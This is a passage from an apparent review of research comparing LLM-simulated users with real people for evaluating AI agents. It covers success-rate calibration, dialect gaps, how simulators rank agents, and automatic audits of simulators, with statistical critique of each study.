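Seshadri and colleagues compared people with only one simulator, GPT-4o, so their study can't show what simulators have in common. It does show how much the comparison depends on who takes part. About 340 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The instructions gave the customer an email address to open with and left out names and personalities, which removed many differences in how customers identify themselves.

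With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The simulated success rate was 50.0% only because the researchers chose three tasks from each level of simulated success, from 0% to 100%.

The US participants were either White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with SAE speakers and 39.4% of those with AAVE speakers. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

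| US age group | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The last figure in the table comes from only 22 people, so the apparent decline with age is uncertain. The overall difference between the groups is more certain, but because of the recruitment rule, race and dialect always varied together, so the study can't separate their effects. With African American Vernacular English speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%).

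A simulator could match people on message length, politeness and number of turns and still fail to reveal the 11-point difference in how well the agent serves the two groups. Both groups wrote almost equally long messages (12.6 and 12.4 words), used polite words about equally often (19.1% and 19.7% of messages) and needed about 15 turns. GPT-4o used polite words twice as often as either group, yet the agent's success rate with it (50.0%) was almost the same as with Standard American English speakers.

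Nationality mattered less. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations with people in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and these differences were not statistically significant. The calibration errors were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. Because the researchers recruited Nigerian participants through personal contacts instead of Prolific, these figures may also reflect who was easy to reach.

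### Who caused the failures?

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. They blamed both for 2.2% of the failures with simulated users and 11.1% of those with people. The rest had other causes.

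With only 45 conversations on each side, a difference this large in the agent's share would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers also made the judgements themselves, and they may often have known from the tone of a conversation which kind of customer it was.

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend most of her time on the agent's own mistakes. She would see fewer failures in which a customer misunderstood a question or left out part of the request. A good agent could prevent some of these by asking again.

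But a participant can also "fail" by forgetting a line on an instruction sheet that real customers don't have. Some of the 62.2% therefore comes from an answer key that assumes the customer remembers everything, and that part may be weak evidence about real shoppers.

### Are simulators too pessimistic about the hardest tasks?

The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants on the three tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and in 39.0% on the three tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. They repeat both claims in the abstract of the version they published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

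Part of the first result would appear even if the simulator behaved exactly like people. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Researchers who pick tasks that always failed therefore include some that failed by chance, and those tasks will tend to do better on any later test, an effect called regression to the mean.

Its size depends on how much the tasks' true success rates vary. The 2024 τ-bench results for gpt-4o give a rough idea: it solved 61% of retail tasks on a single trial and just under 25% on all eight. If the true rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.9 and 0.6, the corresponding figures are 60% and 23%. On that assumption, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected success rate of

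(k + 0.9) / (5 + 1.5)

For the tasks that never succeeded, the formula gives 14%, so regression to the mean explains a little less than half of the 30.8% and leaves about 17 points unexplained. For the tasks with three successes, the formula gives 60%, the same as the observed rate, because these tasks were already at the average. Regression therefore explains none of their fall to 39.0%.

However, each group contains only three tasks, so the two remaining gaps are uncertain. Each is about two standard errors, and they are the largest of six. If the simulator matched people perfectly, about a quarter of such studies would still show at least one gap of two standard errors, and about 3% would show at least two. The pattern may well be real, but 18 tasks are too few to show how large it is.

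Under the same model, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 10 points in this study, because of regression and the small number of tasks. Those two causes could account for most of the 15.1-point error for US participants. The 11.7-point error for Standard American English speakers is only slightly more than they would produce, but the 20.3-point error for African American Vernacular English speakers is too large for them to explain fully.

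We also have good reason to expect a real difference between simulators and people on the hardest tasks. A simulator that misunderstands an instruction may do so on every run, so the agent never succeeds. People interpret and phrase the same request differently, so some of them will avoid the problem. Simulated users caused 40% of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined, so such mistakes aren't rare.

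These results are compatible with the general inflation Zhou and colleagues found. A simulator can make a few tasks too hard and still overstate the average success rate. If the 18 tasks were run again, the formula predicts a simulated success rate of about 52%, 7 points above the US human rate, with a standard error of about 4 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from the African American Vernacular English speakers, who made up almost half of the US sample, far more than their share of the population.

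Regression to the mean is much less of a problem for Zhou and colleagues, because they grouped tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators. But their calibration error doesn't show the direction of each gap, so it can't confirm whether people do better than simulators on the hardest tasks.

Both teams had people talk to only one agent. They could therefore measure how far simulated success rates were from human ones, but not whether the shared bias helps some agents more than others, which is what would lead a developer to choose the wrong agent.

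## Do agent rankings from simulators hold when people do the judging?

Simulators usually rank clearly strong agents above clearly weak ones, as people do, but they are less reliable at ranking strong agents against each other. In the most direct test so far, simulators from two companies agreed closely on a ranking of models, but both ranked several of the same models differently than people did.

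In the earlier model, a bias common to all agents cancels when a developer compares two of them. Of the shared biases, only c(a) can put agents in the wrong order, because it helps some more than others. The two large τ-bench studies with human customers couldn't measure c(a) because each used only one agent.

Such a bias could arise because simulated users make different requests than real users do. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), real chatbot users mostly look for information or ask for a piece of text, while simulated users often ask for an analysis or for guidance on a method. A chatbot that explains methods well but writes poorly would rank higher with simulators than with people.

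### Fifteen models and an upset user

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models manage another person's emotions. Its 213 test scenarios include comforting someone who has lost a job, winning over a reserved new roommate, refusing a late refund without enraging the customer, and making up for forgetting an anniversary.

The simulator plays the other person and also keeps the score. After each reply, it updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. Each scenario has a starting value, a success value and a failure value for both. If a number x ends up closer to success than it started, it scores

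f = (x − x_start) / (x_success − x_start)

up to a maximum of 1. Movement towards the failure value counts in the same way, down to −1. If a customer's anger starts at 75, the success value is 30 and the conversation ends at 57, the score for anger is −18/−45, or 0.4. The final score is a weighted average of the two, which the leaderboard multiplies by 100.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 15 models twice, once with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the simulator and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then had 42 people play the same characters. Each person talked with two anonymous models side by side and chose the one that had handled the situation better, considering both how the conversation felt and the scenario's goal. The researchers used the 4,416 choices to calculate an Elo rating for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another would be chosen about 64% of the time.

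| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank with people | Elo with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1548 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1593 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 | 1487 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1616 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1478 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1606 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1536 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1484 |

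Each simulator favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max came third when it also played the user, but 11th with DeepSeek as the user. DeepSeek came second with itself and tenth with Qwen. Running a second simulator was enough to expose this, as one would expect of a simulator-specific error. (MiniMax-M2.5 gained 9.2 points when DeepSeek replaced Qwen, slightly more than DeepSeek's own 8.9, so a model can also gain that much for other reasons.)

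When comparing a simulator's ranking with another ranking, Zhu and colleagues therefore left out the simulator's own model. The two simulators' rankings then had a Spearman's ρ of 0.93. Their correlations with the human ranking were lower, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### What both simulators missed

People ranked the two Gemini models first and second, but neither simulator ranked either of them in its top three. Both simulators ranked Claude first and Kimi fourth or fifth, while people ranked Claude fourth and Kimi tenth. The Elo ratings imply that a person would choose Gemini 3 Flash over Kimi about two times in three, yet Kimi scored higher with both simulators.

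The published ranks also show that trusting only the verdicts both simulators shared would have been only slightly more reliable than trusting Qwen3-Max alone. Excluding the two models used as simulators leaves 13 models, which form 78 pairs. People reversed Qwen3-Max's order in 16 of these pairs (21%) and DeepSeek's in 18 (23%). The simulators agreed on 70 pairs, and people reversed 13 of those (19%).

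A simulator's error on a model is the model's rank with that simulator minus its rank with people. The two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.87, so by the earlier formula for correlated errors, they count as about 1.1 independent simulators. Noise in the human ranking raises this correlation because it shifts both errors equally. With about 590 comparisons per model, the difference between two models' Elo ratings has a standard error of roughly 20 points, or more if the 42 people had consistent personal tastes. But in eight of the 13 pairs where both simulators agreed on the order and people reversed it, the models' human ratings were more than 40 points apart, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the reversals.

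Zhu and colleagues read some of the conversations to find out why. They noticed that Gemini often used phrases that put it on the user's side, such as "let's figure this out together", whereas Claude's replies more often sounded like those of an outside helper. Kimi sometimes wrote an inner monologue in the middle of a reply, which several participants found unnatural. The researchers suggest that these cues affected the simulators' judgments less than people's.

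This explanation is plausible but untested, and it may not account for Doubao, which also rose four places when people did the judging and which the researchers don't discuss. Another possibility is that people disagree with the simulators mainly about how well agents comfort someone in distress. With Qwen3-Max as the user, Claude's average was 5.8 points above Gemini 3 Flash's, and almost all of that lead came from the comfort scenarios, where Claude scored 56.5 and Gemini 34.0. Human ratings for each type of scenario would test this possibility.

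The simulators' shared error could also come from their instructions. Both used the same character descriptions and the same start, success and failure values. Under the prompt, the simulator should not accept apologies too quickly and should normally change each number by no more than 8 points per turn. If those rules give too little weight to a friendly phrase, so will any model that follows them. The simulator both plays the user and keeps the score, so the error could be in what it said or in how it scored the replies. Having the simulators score the human conversations would help separate the two.

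The researchers also trained two smaller models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. The larger one scored 28.7 with Qwen3-Max, higher than any of the 15 models on the leaderboard. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user, it scored 18.9, which would place it eighth. The human comparison covered only the original 15 models, so it doesn't show where people would rank the trained model.

### Nine assistants for maths and writing

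In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. The workers chose a problem or topic that interested them, talked for more than 20 minutes on average, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. They were paid, but they had more of a goal of their own than someone playing an invented customer.

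The researchers then replaced each person with GPT-4o and had a judge model, also GPT-4o, rate the simulated conversation. The basic simulator received only the problem or topic and some background, and it reasoned before each message. Other versions also received a profile drawn from the person's real conversation, which could include what the person understood, how they wrote and how they responded to the assistant.

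User profiles raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. The best profile for tutoring described only how the person interacted, while the best for document writing included everything. Dou and colleagues split each of the nine assistants' conversations into three groups, by difficulty or type of document, and correlated the 27 average ratings. These figures therefore don't compare rankings of the nine assistants, but the paper's appendix also gives the correlation over the nine.

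| Spearman's ρ with human ratings | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 groups, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 27 groups, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants, no profile | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Nine assistants, same profile as above | 0.88 | 0.37 |

In tutoring, even the basic simulator ranked the assistants almost as people did. In document writing, all versions of the simulator did poorly, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.47. One reason is that people rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82 over 51 conversations each. If ratings of the same assistant had a standard deviation of just 1 point, chance alone would typically produce a spread that wide among seven equally good assistants.

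The other two assistants, both small Phi-3 models, averaged 7.45 and 5.92 with people. The simulators also rated the worst one far below the others. Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings instead of the ranks, was therefore 0.93 with the full profile, although Spearman's ρ was only 0.37. Reporting only the 0.93 would overstate how well the simulator ranks assistants, because that figure mainly reflects one outlier.

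The benefit of profiles may also be partly circular. If a bad assistant frustrates someone, a profile based on that conversation can describe the person as easily frustrated. The simulator then acts frustrated with the same assistant and gives it a low rating that matches the human one, even if the simulator didn't react to the assistant's mistakes. A fairer test would use a profile from a conversation with a different assistant.

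Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants with their best simulators, and GPT-5 came first. They did not check this larger ranking with people. For document writing, 17 of the 18 assistants received interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, which is close to the range where the simulators had failed to reproduce the human order.

### Talking to the agent or reading the conversation

People can evaluate an agent by talking to it or by reading its conversations with a simulator. Readers can correct a judge model's inaccurate ratings, but they can't change what the simulated user said. If no simulated user misunderstands the agent's question, readers won't see how the agent handles a misunderstanding. The people who rated satisfaction for *GAUGE*, for instance, only read transcripts, so their ratings couldn't be used to check whether its simulated customers behaved like real ones.

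Dou and colleagues' results help separate errors in rating conversations from errors in simulating the user. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations, its ratings over the 27 groups correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing. When GPT-4o also played the user, without a profile, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.55. Replacing the participants therefore reduced agreement more than replacing their ratings did. The best profiles recovered much of the loss in tutoring (0.77) but less of it in document writing (0.70).

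Different people can also get different results from the same agent. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of these only one reached the right answer. Someone who reads a single transcript would not see this difference.

Logs, a third source, come from people with real needs, but each person responded only to the agent they used. To test another agent, a developer has to guess what that person would have said to it.

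### Replaying developers' coding sessions

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, made such guesses from recorded coding sessions. Language models list what the developer wanted in each recording, what would satisfy each request and what prompted it. The simulator uses this list to respond to a new agent. For example, if the developer complained that the original agent saved a change too early, the simulator complains only if the new agent also saves one too early.

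Five models each attempted 58 of these tasks. Their score was the share of goals met, adjusted for how much work the user had to do:

score = goals met × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent met 60% of the goals, but the simulated user sent seven messages and the real user had sent five, the agent would score 60% × 6/8, or 45%.

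Kim and colleagues' simulator-based ranking put Claude Opus 5.5 first, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3. Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with coding agents, had the same order except that Kimi was ahead of Luna, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.80. An earlier simulator-based ranking, SWE-Together, reached 0.60. Kim and colleagues suggest that their ranking may be closer to how real users judge the agents. But five agents make only ten pairs, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is a single pair. A random order would reach at least 0.80 about 4% of the time and at least 0.60 about 12% of the time.

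The ranking also varied with how much detail developers gave in their opening request. GPT-6 Sol and Luna took the first two places on the 26 tasks with a detailed request, while Opus and Sonnet took them on the 32 with a brief one. This pattern is uncertain because the groups are small and each agent ran each task once. If it holds, a simulator that states all its requirements at the start would favour the GPT models over the Claude models. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to give information early, so this tendency could be a source of c(a).

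Kim and colleagues also asked 16 developers to read replays of their own sessions with three agents. The developers first predicted how they would rank the agents, then ranked the replays without knowing which agent was which. Fourteen gave a different order from the one they had predicted, and ten gave a different first choice. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so random ranking would change the order for about 13 of the 16 developers (five in six) and the first choice for about 11 (two in three). The study therefore shows that the developers predicted their blind rankings poorly, but not that the blind rankings were right. None of the developers went on to use the agents on the same task.

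### Do the same conversations succeed and fail?

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested simulators one conversation at a time. Their method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), turns a recorded conversation into a vector, then into written instructions for simulating that user. They used 483 of the human τ-bench conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study to check whether the agent succeeded with the simulator where it had succeeded with the person.

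The agent succeeded in 61% of the conversations with people. The difference between this and the simulated success rate depended on which model played the user.

| Simulator | Difference without CUE | Difference with CUE | Match score without CUE | Match score with CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points | 0.56 | 0.57 |
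| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The match score is a macro-F1, the average of how well the simulator reproduces the successes and how well it reproduces the failures. A simulator whose successes were unrelated to the human ones would score about 0.5. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't reach 1, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If task difficulty varied as in the previous section's beta model, two runs with equally realistic users would score only about 0.7. On that rough scale, 0.62 is a real improvement but still short of a perfect simulator's score. The 0.62 may also be slightly too high, because the vector comes from the completed conversation and could retain some information about how it ended.

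Kantharuban and Mueller also compared why the agent failed with simulated users and with people. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the ordinary simulator, about a quarter of the simulated failures would have to change type to match the human mix. With CUE and newly generated characters instead of copies of the participants, 18% would have to change. This matters for rankings because agents have different weaknesses. If simulated customers get stuck at the identity check more often than people do, an agent with strict checks will rank too low, even if the average success rate is right.

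All the human conversations used the same agent, though. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that they didn't test whether reproducing successes and failures more accurately also preserves the ranking of several agents.

### How much can so few agents show?

Even the best of these comparisons includes only 14 agents, so the correlations are uncertain. A rough 95% interval comes from converting ρ to

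z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

then adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1.06 / (n − 3)), where n is the number of agents, and converting both ends back. The interval shows how much ρ might have varied if the researchers had chosen other, similar agents.

| Comparison with people | Agents | What the people did | ρ | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | 14 | Talked to two models and chose one | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
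| Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | Same conversations | 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| Dou and colleagues, tutoring with profile | 9 | Talked to one assistant and rated it | 0.88 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Dou and colleagues, documents with profile | 9 | Talked to one assistant and rated it | 0.37 | −0.41 to 0.84 |

The 27 groups in SimulatorArena don't solve this problem, because three groups that share an assistant aren't three independent tests of whether the simulator can rank assistants. The same uncertainty affects comparisons with logged behaviour. In one such comparison, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the best of six simulators reached a Kendall's τ of 0.67 across nine agents.

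A few very weak agents can also inflate a simulator's correlation with human rankings. In EIBench, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B ranked 14th and 15th with both simulators and with people. Without these two agents, ρ falls from 0.82 to 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and from 0.70 to 0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The lower figures matter more to a developer who has already ruled out the weak models. Her remaining candidates may be nearly equal, and the judge models in GAUGE often put near-equal agents in the wrong order even when the overall correlation was high.

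## Can a better simulator make the human check unnecessary?

A better simulator doesn't make the human check unnecessary, because only a comparison with people can show that it is better. Developers have rewritten prompts, trained models on what people wrote and built audits that score simulators automatically. Most of these remedies rely on evidence from people. A change that makes a simulator more human in some ways can also make its success rates less accurate.

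### Prompting for a more realistic customer

The easiest way to improve a simulator is to rewrite its prompt. After studying how their 451 participants behaved, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini, as the simulated customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the standard τ-bench prompt on 50 tasks, half retail and half airline, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

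| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Messages that sound unsure | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with signs of frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages signalling a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
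| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The first three behaviours became more human-like and the next four became less so. Signs of frustration became rarer, although the prompt included an instruction to show them.

Calibration error and the score for reactions to errors, two of the index's six parts, account for almost all of its 6.3-point fall. The reaction score, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, averages the scores for three counts. The rates in the table imply about 70 for frustration and 67 for changes of plan, so the third, accusing words, must have scored only about 14. Zhou and colleagues don't give the rate of accusing words, so the new customer may have accused the agent far more often than people do, or almost never.

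The rise in calibration error is uncertain too. If the 50 tasks were spread evenly over the five difficulty groups, even a perfect simulator that ran each task once would typically show an error of about 0.15 when compared with one group of people. On all 165 tasks, the standard GPT-5-mini customer had an error of 0.10, not 0.18. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment and don't rule out prompting, but they think it shows that closing the gap is not straightforward, since improving some behaviours can worsen others.

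### Training on what people wrote

A developer can also change the model. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that most simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants, which is nearly the opposite of the role they play in a test. The researchers instead used logs of people's conversations with chatbots to train models to write the person's next message, given a short statement of what the person wanted and the conversation so far.

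The resulting simulator, UserLM-8B, matched human messages more closely than prompted assistants did. When it played the user in maths and coding conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues take the drop as a sign that realistic users are harder to serve. But a simulator that mistakenly leaves out necessary information would also lower the success rate, and distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring the success rate with people on the same tasks. On τ-bench, where this has been measured, the agent did worse with some specialised simulators, including UserLM-8B, than with people, probably because the simulators had trouble following their instructions.

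For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions with the help of one of two chatbots, so they knew the outcome of each conversation. They fine-tuned a simulator on some of these conversations and used it to predict how accurate people would be on the remaining questions. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with the human results by more than 0.20. This is direct evidence that training can improve predictions of human accuracy, which is what a tester cares about, at least for new questions of the same kind, but it is weak evidence that the improvement would extend to a third chatbot.

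Training a simulator increases the need for human data, because a developer can't test it fairly on the conversations it learned from. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept their own human conversations out of training. They recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it.

### Automatic audits

An audit scores the simulator itself, ideally without a new human study each time. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, offer six metrics. Three measure how widely the simulator exercises the agent's tools. One of these is the transition entropy, which is high when the agent's next tool call is hard to predict from its last:

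TE = average over tools i of (−Σ_j p_ij log₂ p_ij) / log₂ N

Here p_ij is how often tool j follows tool i, and N is the number of tools. If an agent with four tools always looks up the order after checking the customer's identity, the identity tool contributes 0. If the agent splits evenly between two next steps, the identity tool contributes 0.5. The measure helps find untested parts of an agent, but real customers who mostly want refunds would score low on it.

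Another metric counts the agent failures that the simulator exposes, as identified by judge models, and a fifth measures cost. To assess realism, a judge model checks whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge, but it has no human message for comparison. Lu and colleagues argue that this consistency is a reasonable proxy for realism because the profiles and other instructions come from real customer conversations or domain experts. However, a simulated customer can fit its profile perfectly and still be far more patient than the person it represents.

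*ARGUS*, the agenda-based simulator mentioned earlier, also checks whether a simulated user follows its scenario's requirements, which takes a scenario but no recording of a person. *MirrorBench* (2026), however, uses human messages from four public collections of conversations. It compares the variety of the simulator's vocabulary with people's and uses judge models to assess how human the messages seem. It deliberately does not measure whether the agent completes the task, so a high score is evidence about how a simulator writes, not about whether it would give the right success rate.

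### Ten deliberate faults

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, at UCLA and the leaderboard company Arena, tested the audits to find out what a good score means. They started with recorded sessions in which people and an agent built things such as apps, games and logos. A model turned each session into a profile of the user, and GPT-5.6 Terra used that profile to play the same person with another agent. The researchers then replayed each session with a deliberate fault in the simulator's setup.

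They scored both versions with metrics adapted from VISTA and two studies described earlier, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together. For each metric, they subtracted the faulty replay's score from the normal replay's score and averaged the differences. They counted a fault as detected by a set of metrics if the 95% interval for this average was entirely above zero for at least one metric in the set, either for individual replays or for groups of 100.

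| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied because the person disliked the original agent | detected | detected | detected |
| Accepts broken work | detected | missed | missed |
| Stops early | missed | missed | detected |
| States all requirements at the start | detected | detected | detected |
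| Pursues a different goal | missed | detected | missed |
| Forgets its constraints | missed | missed | detected |
| Writes in a different style | detected | missed | detected |
| Switches language | detected | detected | missed |
| Debugs the agent's work | detected | detected | detected |

Together, the three sets detect every fault except favouritism, the most damaging one for a ranking. In the earlier model, favouritism adds directly to c(a), the bias that helps one agent more than another.

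Detecting a fault in a simulated user also doesn't guarantee a lower overall score. SimulatorArena detected users who accepted broken work, but its combined score was higher for the faulty replay in about two-thirds of the pairs. VISTA's and SWE-Together's combined scores were also higher for the faulty replay, in 63% and 71% of pairs. One reason for SWE-Together's result is that its metrics treat fewer user corrections as better, and users who accepted everything made about seven fewer. That makes sense for rating an agent, but it rewards a simulated user who overlooks the agent's mistakes.

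Simulated users sometimes accept incomplete work even without a deliberate fault. In one session, a person wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the two image files, while another supplied only text prompts for an image generator. The normal simulated user called both packages "perfect".

### A suite with three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite. Its first level tests whether the simulator ranks agents correctly. A judge model labels the user's reactions, and each agent receives the score

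(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions, including stops)

An agent with six acceptances, one stop, two corrections and one request for an extension would score (6 + 1 − 2)/10 = 0.5. The researchers rank agents by this score and compare the ranking with one based on real users' reactions. A stop counts in the agent's favour even if the user has given up, so the score measures something closer to apparent satisfaction than to finished work.

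The second level compares simulated users with real ones as a group. It covers what kinds of requests they make, how long and varied their messages are, how they react after an error, and how much of the information comes from them instead of the agent. For kinds of request, the score is the overlap between two distributions:

S = 100 × Σ min(p_sim, p_real)

If real users ask for refinements in 50% of messages, report bugs in 30% and tell the agent to continue in 20%, and the shares for simulated users are 60%, 10% and 30%, the overlap is 50 + 10 + 20 = 80.

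The third level checks whether the simulated user in each replay kept the goal, constraints and style of the person it represents. This requires judgement, since a different agent may reasonably lead the same person to a different choice. In another YouTube session, a beginner asked the agent for channel ideas and chose alternate history. The simulated user, talking to a different agent, chose a channel about hidden internet systems. VISTA's goal metric gave this replay full marks, while the new suite's judge classed it as a major change of goal. Both verdicts are defensible because the person started without a fixed topic.

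The new suite detects all ten faults, but Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed both the faults and the suite, and they developed the suite in response to what the other suites missed. Some of its checks match a fault almost exactly. For example, one check covers constraints, and one of the faulty simulators forgets them. The result shows that these checks detect the problems they were made for, but faults designed by another team would be a harder test.

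The new suite detected favouritism and SimulatorArena missed it, but the difference was again small. The fault lowered agreement with the reference ranking (Kendall's τ) by 0.04 in the new suite and by 0.03 in SimulatorArena, where the interval just reached zero. The difference was clearer in a second experiment, which compared groups of normal replays with groups in which the simulator always favoured the chosen agents. The new ranking measure scored a normal group above a biased one 99% of the time, while the best metric from any earlier suite did so 64% of the time.

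The suite's own behavioural level did not reveal the fault, because its average score was higher for the biased group about 75% of the time. The fault showed only when the researchers compared the agents' ranking with one from real users, which is itself a human check.

Simulators that stopped too early also scored higher at the behavioural level. The normal simulator wrote more messages than real users, so cutting its conversations short brought their length closer to that of real ones.

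People also had trouble spotting the faults. When raters compared a normal replay with a faulty one, they identified the faulty one only 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. But the two raters may have understood the question differently, since they gave the same answer on only 10% of the pairs with a language switch, which should have been easy to notice. If the 56% is accurate, having people read a few transcripts is a weak way to approve a simulator.

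### Six simulators, no overall winner

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 people writing in 23 languages. The reference ranking of nine agents came from about 1,000 other sessions per agent. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for the three levels.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Resembling users as a group | Resembling the individual | Overall |
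|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena method with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at every level. The SimulatorArena method ranked agents best, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs of agents as real users did (Kendall's τ = 0.67). The Sonnet 5 simulator came closest to real users as a group but ordered only 26 pairs correctly (τ = 0.44). A difference of four pairs among nine agents is small, so a test with other agents could easily reverse the order of these two simulators.

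The more realistic simulators in the table did not consistently rank agents better. In the 14 pairs left after excluding one tie in the group scores, the simulator that resembled users more closely as a group had the higher ranking score in seven and the lower one in seven. Resemblance to individual users was a better guide, agreeing with the ranking scores in ten of 14 pairs. Six simulators are too few to establish either pattern, but the one that most resembled users as a group was not the best at ranking agents.

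The reference ranking has its own weakness, because the same judge model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users. If it labels sarcasm as approval, for example, it may do so for both groups, and the two rankings could agree because they share the same errors.

### Resembling users and predicting results

Developers use simulators both to train agents and to evaluate them. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that these uses call for different qualities. For training, the simulator should act as a real user would in each situation, so that the agent learns to respond to realistic behaviour. For evaluation, it should predict the agent's performance:

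|M(A, U) − M(A, U*)| ≤ ε

M is a measure such as the success rate, A is the agent, U and U* are the real and simulated users, and ε is the largest error the developer will accept.

They also explain why the right ranking may not be enough. Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of people. One simulator puts these rates at 5% and 80%, and another puts them at 15% and 25%. Both rank the agents correctly, but only the second simulator's estimates are close to the true rates.

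To test whether the two aims go together, Bernard and Balog took dialogues from five collections, on subjects such as bus timetables, restaurants and shopping. They reduced each dialogue to four kinds of action: users make queries or give feedback, and agents ask for more information or answer. From each collection, they estimated how likely each action was to follow another and built a simulator with a particular temperament, such as impatient and critical. They then treated each collection's users in turn as the real ones and compared the other four simulators with them.

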